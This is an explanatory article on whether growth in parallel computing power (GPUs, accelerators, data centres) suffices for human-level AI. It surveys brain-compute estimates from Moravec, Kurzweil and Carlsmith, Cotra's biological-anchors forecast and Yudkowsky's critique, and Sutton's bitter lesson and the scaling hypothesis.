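# Is more parallel computing power enough to produce human-level or superhuman AI?

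## The question and the hardware behind it

Parallel computing means carrying out many calculations at the same time instead of one after another. Since about 2005, computer chips have gained speed mainly in this way, and companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) on hundreds of thousands of parallel chips that work together. Chip designers, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether more parallel computing power is enough to produce AI that matches or surpasses people.

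Jon Peddie, a market analyst who follows the graphics-chip industry, chaired a panel of chip designers at the Multicore Developers Conference in San Jose, California, on 27 March 2012. In *Panel ponders many-core ICs tripping 'the singularity'*, Clarke (2012) reported for the trade paper EE Times that Peddie asked them whether many-core processors would bring about machines with superhuman intelligence, an event that some writers call the singularity. A core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions, and a chip with several cores can do several things at once. A many-core chip has dozens to many thousands of simple cores. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

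Peddie's premise, as GfxSpeak (2012) announced it before the event, was an extrapolation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. On x86 processors, the family inside most personal computers, the trend pointed to computing power equal to the human brain's between 2020 and 2030. Including GPUs and similar chips moved the date up to between 2015 and 2020. In an earlier talk, covered in CRN's *GDC*, Peddie had expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in raw arithmetic by 2015. These dates concern only how many operations a machine can perform, and the panellists disagreed about whether such a machine would also think.

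Pradeep Dubey, of Intel's parallel computing labs, was the most confident. He said a supercomputer running at one petaflops, or 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, could already simulate a cat's brain. By his figures, a human brain has 20 to 30 times as many neurons and 1,000 times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. Scaling by synapses gives 1,000 petaflops, or one exaflops, and Dubey thought a complete simulation of a human brain was five or six years away. But if the cat simulation left out something that matters for thought, a version a thousand times larger would leave it out too. Dubey also said engineers could build hardware that mimics neurons, or ignore the brain's design and treat intelligence as a problem of data and statistics. This last approach is much closer to how today's AI came about.

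Ian Oliver, a director at the processor-design company Imagination Technologies, objected that simulating a brain is not the same as thinking or having emotional intelligence. He suspected that engineers had the wrong model of memory, and he described the brain as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. He also pointed to experiments in which engineers evolved circuit designs by trial and selection. The resulting circuits were more brain-like than conventional ones and hard to use, which Oliver took as a sign that computer intelligence and human intelligence are distinct. This evidence is thin, and easier to dismiss than his point about simulation, because a circuit can be hard to use for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

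Mike Rayfield, who ran the mobile business at the GPU maker Nvidia, called the number of cores a red herring. According to Clarke, Dubey disagreed, arguing that more cores are better because machines that work through enormous amounts of data can find correlations in it, if not causes. He added that people can build planes but can't build birds, meaning that a machine may outdo nature at a task without copying nature's design.

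### Why chips went parallel

A processor carries out instructions at a pace set by the pulses of a clock. For decades designers made chips faster in large part by speeding up the clock, and existing programs ran faster on each new chip without being rewritten. The programmer Herb Sutter described the end of these gains in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, published in the magazine Dr. Dobb's in March 2005. Intel's chips had reached two gigahertz (two billion pulses a second) in August 2001, and the trend up to 2003 pointed to ten gigahertz by the time he wrote. But clock speeds leveled off around the start of 2003, and in autumn 2004 Intel gave up its plans for a four-gigahertz chip. Its new Pentium 4 that November ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports that some forecasters had predicted in 2002 that processors would reach 30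 gigahertz by 2010.

Growth in overall performance slowed along with growth in clock speed. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) found that performance on standard test programs improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

Heat was the main obstacle to faster clocks. According to *The Revolution Inside the Box*, power consumption rises with the cube of the clock frequency, so doubling the clock speed takes about eight times the power, nearly all of which becomes heat that the cooling must remove. Adding a second core at the original speed only doubles the power. If the work divides evenly between two cores, both designs do twice as much per second, but the single faster core uses about four times as much power as the two slower cores combined.

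Transistors, meanwhile, kept shrinking. In earlier decades a smaller transistor had also drawn proportionately less power, so designers could fit more of them into the same area without producing more heat. This relation, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) describes the shift to multicore chips as partly a response to that failure. Designers still got more transistors with every generation, and from about 2005 they used them to add cores. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp later found transistor counts still growing exponentially, with 19 billion in one AMD processor, and expected the additional transistors to provide yet more cores. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors*, 2026).

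Extra cores help only if there is work to give them. A program in which each step needs the result of the one before runs no faster on 64 cores than on one. Sutter warned that multicore chips would do almost nothing for most programs then in use. *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe* reports that David Patterson, a computer architect at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point at a supercomputing conference in 2008. He said that if a 64-core laptop replaced a 32-core one, everyone would bet against it getting more of a laptop's usual work done, even though the whole industry had bet on it.

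Patterson's worry rests on the difference between parallel throughput and serial depth. Parallel throughput is the number of operations a machine completes per second when the work can run side by side. Serial depth is the number of steps that must run one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding cores raises throughput but doesn't reduce serial depth, and Amdahl's law expresses this limit as a formula. Ordinary laptop programs have little work that can run side by side, but neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, have an enormous amount.

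### What a GPU does with a matrix

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative numbers with zero. When several inputs go through a layer together, the calculation is a matrix multiplication: one grid of numbers times another. A very small one looks like this:

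$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the left-hand grid holds the weights of one unit in the layer, and each column of the middle grid is one input. The 19 is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, from the top row and the first column. The other three results come from the other pairings of a row with a column, calculated in the same way.

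Such work is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a petaflops machine runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Multiplying a grid of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes M × N × K multiplications, each with an addition. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts this as 2 × M × N × K FLOP, which comes to 16 FLOP for the example above.

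The four results, 19, 22, 43 and 50, can be calculated independently of one another. A single core would take eight multiply-and-add steps in a row, while four cores, each calculating one result, would take two. With still more hardware, all eight multiplications could happen at once, leaving only the additions to do afterwards. The number of addition rounds grows very slowly with the number of products. Adding up K products in pairs takes log<sub>2</sub> K rounds, so a sum of 8,192 products takes only 13.

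A real GPU is well suited to multiplications of that size. Multiplying two grids of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP and yields 67 million results. The GPU divides the grid of results into rectangular tiles, say 256 by 128, and assigns each tile to one of its multiprocessors, which are clusters of simple cores. The multiprocessor loads a strip of each input grid, multiplies them, adds the products to a running total and moves on to the next strips. It has special units called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks, for example four numbers by four, with a single instruction. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 multiprocessors, so it would need 19 rounds to process the 2,048 tiles. Its clock runs at only 1.41 gigahertz, well under half the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. But each multiprocessor performs about 2,000 FLOP per tick, which gives the GPU a peak of 312 trillion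 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. At that peak, the whole multiplication would take about 3.5 thousandths of a second.

The B200, a later Nvidia GPU, has 148 active multiprocessors, each with 128 simple cores and four tensor cores, by Lockwood's figures. It therefore has 148, 592 or nearly 19,000 cores, depending on what one counts as a core, which makes Rayfield's remark about a red herring look more reasonable. The peak number of operations per second is a better guide, though chips often fall well short of it.

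One reason is that the work has to fill the chip. In one of Nvidia's examples, a multiplication that divides into exactly 108 tiles occupies the A100 for one round. A slightly larger one divides into 117, and the last nine tiles need a second round, which takes nearly as long as the first but leaves more than 90% of the multiprocessors idle.

The other common reason is memory bandwidth, which is how fast data can move between a chip's memory and its cores. The older V100 GPU can perform about 139 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Nvidia calculated the effect on a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If 512 examples pass through together, the chip uses each weight it fetches many times and performs 315 FLOP per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed. With one example at a time, it performs about one FLOP per byte, and nearly all of its arithmetic capacity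 goes unused.

Neural networks suit this hardware because so much of their work is large matrix multiplication. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, spends most of its FLOP on this operation (Gordic, 2025, *Inside NVIDIA GPUs*). Larger matrices suit the hardware better because doubling the sides of two square matrices means four times as much data to move but eight times as much arithmetic. Google built its tensor processing unit, or TPU, around matrix multiplication. The TPU is an AI accelerator, a many-core chip specialised for neural-network arithmetic, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now belong in the same category. Accelerators also work in groups, with each chip handling a share of a calculation. A full group of 8,960 v5p TPUs reaches about four exaflops, according to *How to Think About TPUs*. That is four times what Dubey thought a human brain would need, though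 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than supercomputers normally use. Nvidia specifies about 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre.

Developers use these machines in two phases, training and inference. In training, they run examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for many rounds. The examples within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence because each starts with the weights the last one produced. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. In inference, the finished network answers a question or carries out a task with its weights fixed, and inference compute is the number of operations that takes. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, so a single user's request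 resembles the one-example case above. Companies therefore serve many users at once, which raises the chip's throughput but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

### What "enough" would mean

Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, and superhuman AI can do it clearly better than the best people. Both definitions are broad because machines have long beaten people at particular tasks, as Dubey reminded the panel.

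Writers use different thresholds. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter about a possible "intelligence explosion", discuss systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole, a much higher bar than outdoing the best individual. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's singularity, as CRN describes it, involves computers that match the brain's flexibility as well as its processing power and become self-aware. Peddie compared operations per second. A computer can meet that standard whatever program it runs, so a forecast can be correct by Peddie's measure even if human-level AI is no closer.

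The word "enough" also needs clarifying. Hardly anyone can mean that hardware alone will produce human-level AI, because a chip does nothing without a program. One version of the claim is that existing methods will produce it once they have more computing power. Another is that plentiful computing power will lead researchers, or AI systems themselves, to whatever methods are still missing. If today's methods stopped improving with scale, that would be strong evidence against the first version but much weaker evidence against the second.

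Hardware growth is necessary if human-level AI will not arrive without it, but that would not make it sufficient. Oliver's objection is compatible with growth being necessary, since a thinking machine might need exaflops and also a theory of memory that no one has. Growth could instead be sufficient but unnecessary, if more hardware is one reliable route to human-level AI but a clever enough program could have got there on the machines of 2012. Necessity also depends on the date, since growth that was still necessary in 2012 may have happened by now.

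A more modest claim is that hardware is one of several inputs, along with data and better methods, and that more of one can partly make up for less of another. The question is then how much each contributes. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* attributes a large part of the previous decade's advances to greater training compute, with only a modest role for improvements in the chips themselves. Developers got most of the increase in compute by spending more and buying more chips. These findings are good evidence that computing power mattered a great deal, but they can't show that it is enough, because researchers were improving their methods in the same years.

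## The view that hardware matching the brain brings human-level AI

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so some forecasters use it to estimate how much computing power is enough. They work out how many operations per second a brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power to predict when a machine will match it. Peddie's dates for the 2012 panel came from this kind of calculation. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had published the best-known versions years earlier.

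### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec came to the idea in the early 1970s, while trying to make computers see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his machine was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. Most AI researchers then thought that their computers were fast enough and that they lacked the right theory. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, joked that human-level AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a million times what his computer could do. He thought engineers might close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. As the machine grew, it would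 serve as a platform for evolving the algorithms.

Nobody built it. In the 1980s Moravec replaced his rough figure with one based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and engineers had already written vision programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs

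$$10^{6}\ \text{patches}\times 10\ \text{per second}\times 100\ \text{instructions}=10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does, matching the brain takes 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. This figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power.

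The weak step is the scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second, but he switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. He also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, or a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, so the agreement adds little support.

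Moravec expected computers of this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Errors in the brain estimate change such a date surprisingly little, because computing power grows exponentially. If the power that a given sum buys doubles every T years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of k moves the date by T × log<sub>2</sub> k years. In the late 1990s, performance seemed to double every year. At that pace, a tenfold error shifts the date by just over three years, and a thousandfold error by about ten.

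Moravec argued from a pattern in robotics that fast hardware would lead to intelligence. A million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, ten million to follow a complex grey patch, as a cruise missile does, and 100 million to follow a road. AI researchers' computers had stayed at about a million for decades, and when they became faster in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances. This is good evidence that slow hardware had held the field back, but much weaker evidence that fast hardware will bring the rest of intelligence, because programmers still had to find a method for each of those tasks.

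In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines running at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after he expected the hardware to be cheap. In an essay published by Edge, he also accepted that a very abstract program might produce humanlike intelligence on existing computers, as McCarthy believed, though devising it might take geniuses a lifetime.

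### What Kurzweil thought would supply the software

Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

$$10^{11}\times 10^{3}\times 200=2\times 10^{16}\ \text{calculations per second}$$

He expected supercomputers to reach this figure by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2023. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his more famous forecasts, that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can do and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

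The 2045 date also comes from a hardware calculation, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would add at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second each year, which Kurzweil equated with all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, the capacity added each year would be a billion times larger.

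Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI and said the software of intelligence was also critical. His main plan for getting the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection. By 2030, robots the size of blood cells would scan living brains from inside the capillaries. In a discussion published by Edge, he said he expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. Speech-recognition software that used Watts's models could pick out one speaker against background noise.

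On this account, progress in computing also helps supply the missing software, because brain scanning improves exponentially too. The argument is therefore stronger than a comparison of speeds alone, but it assumes that a detailed enough recording of the brain will reveal how it works. Kurzweil more briefly mentioned another route, in which engineers would combine neural nets with other methods to build machines that could read, and then have them read all of the world's books, magazines and scientific journals.

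### How many operations a brain needs

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

The mechanistic method adds up the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Most of the difference from Kurzweil's estimate comes from the firing rate. He assumed 200 calculations a second in every connection, near the fastest that a typical neuron can fire. At one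 calculation a second per connection, his estimate would be 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, the same as Moravec's.

The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because neuroscientists don't fully know what the visual cortex does and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

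The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain can't do the work of more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. He only briefly discussed the communication method, which starts from how much information moves around the brain.

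He concluded that, given the right software, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He put the chance that a machine needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. He warned that the software might be very hard to create and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. He was estimating how much computing power is enough, so a cleverly designed program might need less.

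Counting more of what happens inside each neuron can raise the estimate to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. A neuron's branches, called dendrites, can produce electrical spikes of their own, so a single neuron resembles a small neural network with several layers more than a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. The estimate mostly leaves out the effects of proteins and genes, which also change how a neuron responds, so people who accept the reasoning treat 10<sup>21</sup> as a minimum. In 2015, the estimate seemed to put human-level machines out of reach for the rest of the century, because chips would run into physical limits first.

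One problem with this argument is that a machine can match what neurons accomplish without imitating how they do it. Some of a neuron's machinery only keeps the cell alive, and some may be a roundabout way of reaching a simple result, but nobody knows how much. Carlsmith found that experts often differ on the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. The argument about physical limits has held up less well. Limits on a single chip don't stop companies from making chips more cheaply and using more of them, and the largest data centre has now passed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

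The table converts each estimate into a number of Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a GPU from 2022 that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The conversion treats instructions, calculations and FLOP as equivalent, which is accurate enough for figures this rough.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.001 |
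| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.01 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Central figure from several methods | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections at 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 20 |
| Dubey, 2012 | Cat simulation, scaled by synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 |
| Detailed neurons | Spikes in dendrites included | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,000,000 |

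### Chips, data centres and lifetimes

A single H100 matches a human brain in raw operations by Carlsmith's central figure. The largest AI data centre has about the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. That equals 1.5 million brains by Carlsmith's central figure, 75,000 by Kurzweil's, and 1.5 by the highest estimate in the table.

The chip compares less well with the brain on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold that much. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

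These figures concern running a mind that already exists. A person also spends years learning, and the equivalent for AI is training. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated the computing in a human upbringing. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposed that it takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 10^{9}\ \text{s}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

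AI developers passed this amount some time ago. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 and that training compute has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP around 2022 and reached about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2026, or 200 human lifetimes. This comparison depends heavily on the brain estimate, since the 2026 figure equals 20,000 lifetimes if a brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second but only about two days of one person's life if it performs 10<sup>21</sup>.

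The same total amount of computing can also be used to learn in very different ways. GPT-3 was a much smaller system than a brain, but it was trained on far more text than a person reads. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which Cotra equated with about 100 lifetimes of reading. Yet its training used only a tenth of the computing a brain does during one upbringing. For each second's worth of reading, GPT-3 used about a thousandth of the operations a brain performs in a second, by Carlsmith's central estimate.

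### Cotra's model and Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with enough impact to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She doubted that a single lifetime of computing would be enough, because babies may be born with knowledge from evolution and the AI systems of 2020 needed far more examples than people do. The lifetime estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was also only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra reasoned that if so little computing could transform the economy, some rich company would probably have done it already.

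She put more weight on estimates based on how neural networks learn, using the formula

$$\text{training compute}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs while doing one second's worth of human work. Cotra's central value was 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times Carlsmith's, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than the brain. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The last term is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with P, the number of weights it has. K and α are constants she estimated from experiments on existing networks.

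The horizon makes an enormous difference. Suppose the model needs 10<sup>13</sup> examples. If each lasts 100 seconds, training takes 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. If each lasts a year, it takes about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. Cotra considered horizons from about a second to several years, and her middle estimates ran from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. She then gave each starting point, or "anchor", a probability of being roughly right for the methods of 2020:

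| Anchor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Computing in one human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% |
| Neural network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% |
| All the computing in animal brains over evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

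*Biological Anchors* combines these with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better methods, and estimates a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It keeps Moravec's idea that computing power is the main bottleneck, but also counts the computation needed for training, which his estimate left out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can plot the available hardware but can't calculate a date from it, because they have no usable graph of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how the two trade off.

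Yudkowsky illustrated this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people can see that chips and brains use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky thought that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they don't know how either would use it to produce intelligence. The comparison is a fair objection to predicting a specific date from the brain's computing power, but it is less convincing against a very rough upper limit. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the model on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If even a wasteful method would work with a certain amount of computing, human-level AI should arrive by the time that amount is affordable, and perhaps much sooner.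 Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew whether the method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she greatly underestimated how much better methods would improve training efficiency. She expected a gain of about 30% a year, and the actual gain was about 200%. With growth in computing power included, she expected capacity to rise 3.6-fold a year, but it rose 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. John Crox checked a later version of her model against measured growth rates and found that the corrected version gave a date of 2030.

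The mistake was in the knowledge term, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could plot. But his suspicion about GPT models now looks wrong. Later models in that family went far past GPT-3, although developers also added new training methods, so nobody has run exactly the test he described. Progress in methods also turned out to be measurable, at least in hindsight. The corrected date of 2030 does not yet show that the model works, because it only matches what many forecasters currently expect.

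### How the forecasts turned out

The predicted hardware arrived, though often late. Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second in about 2012, two years later than he had predicted. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass one exaflops on the standard supercomputer test. Dubey had expected a complete simulation of a human brain four or five years before then.

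Forecasts about price were less accurate. Nvidia's V100, with a peak of about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, cost roughly $10,000 in 2020 by Carlsmith's figures, so $1,000 bought about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. That is only the bottom of his range for the brain, and Peddie had expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2015. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 2,000 times that much computing power by 2023.

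Matching the brain's raw speed was not sufficient. By Moravec's own account, several supercomputers exceeded his 1980s estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> by the early 2000s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, reached about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2020, above the whole of Carlsmith's main range, and no human-level AI followed. Moravec expected governments and companies to reserve such expensive machines for problems in physics, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap hardware. That wait helps explain the timing, since AI advanced quickly once researchers could buy fast GPUs, but they also needed a way to turn the extra speed into ability.

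Copying the brain has not produced human-level AI. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the entire cortex of a mouse, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. The simulation was biologically detailed but ran more slowly than a living cortex, and they did not show it seeing, learning or controlling a body.

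Larger simulations and sharper scans might still fail to explain how a brain works. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. They could record and alter anything inside it, and engineers already knew exactly how it worked. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. This counts against Kurzweil's main plan, which depended on understanding the brain from detailed recordings.

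The less prominent route in his essay did much better. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks that developers trained on vast amounts of text and other data, much as he imagined machines reading the world's literature. Their designers borrowed the general idea of connected neurons but did not need a map of a brain. Moravec also foresaw part of this. In 1998 he described large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, that would learn from big collections of examples and pass the results to every robot. Companies now train and distribute AI in much the same way, but Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second covered only the computer inside the robot.

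## The view that general learning methods need only more computing power

Many AI researchers think general learning methods, which pick up skills from data or experience, become more capable with more computing power. In their view, developers can build human-level AI without copying the brain or even understanding it. Some go further and say the right methods already exist and only need to run on a larger scale.

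### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers who assume that computing power will stay constant see expert knowledge as the main way to improve a program. Building in that knowledge works at first, he argued, but computers become vastly more powerful in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes the one built on expert knowledge.

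Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Neural networks later outdid the statistical programs with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

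The vision networks still had some built-in knowledge. They used convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so they didn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each position. Sutton's lesson therefore works better as advice to build in very little knowledge, all of it very general, than as a rule against building in any.

Sutton's claim is also about which kinds of method work best as computing gets cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get. The claim doesn't imply that any particular existing program will reach human-level AI with more hardware, and Sutton later doubted that language models would.

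The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The "strong" scaling hypothesis is that once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its tasks and data. Branwen compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. He attributed a "weak" version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this version, computing power is important, but researchers still have to invent the brain's components one at a time before scaling each one up.

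Both writers assume there is a method that can use the extra power. Sutton wrote that the expert approach failed when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Branwen dismissed the scaling hypothesis in 2004, when no general algorithm could use unlimited computing power, and changed his mind because such algorithms later appeared. So even the strong hypothesis treats hardware as sufficient only for people who already have the right kind of network and enough data to train it.

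### AlexNet

People who hold this view often point to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The main ideas behind it were decades old. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards from the last layer to the first to find how to adjust each weight. Yann LeCun soon used it to train convolutional networks that read handwritten numbers well.

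But neural networks still couldn't consistently beat other methods. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, they lacked large amounts of training data and affordable computing power. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University supplied the data with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that her team completed in 2009. It grew to over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. The computing power came from GPUs, which became much easier to use for work other than graphics when Nvidia released its CUDA programming system in 2007.

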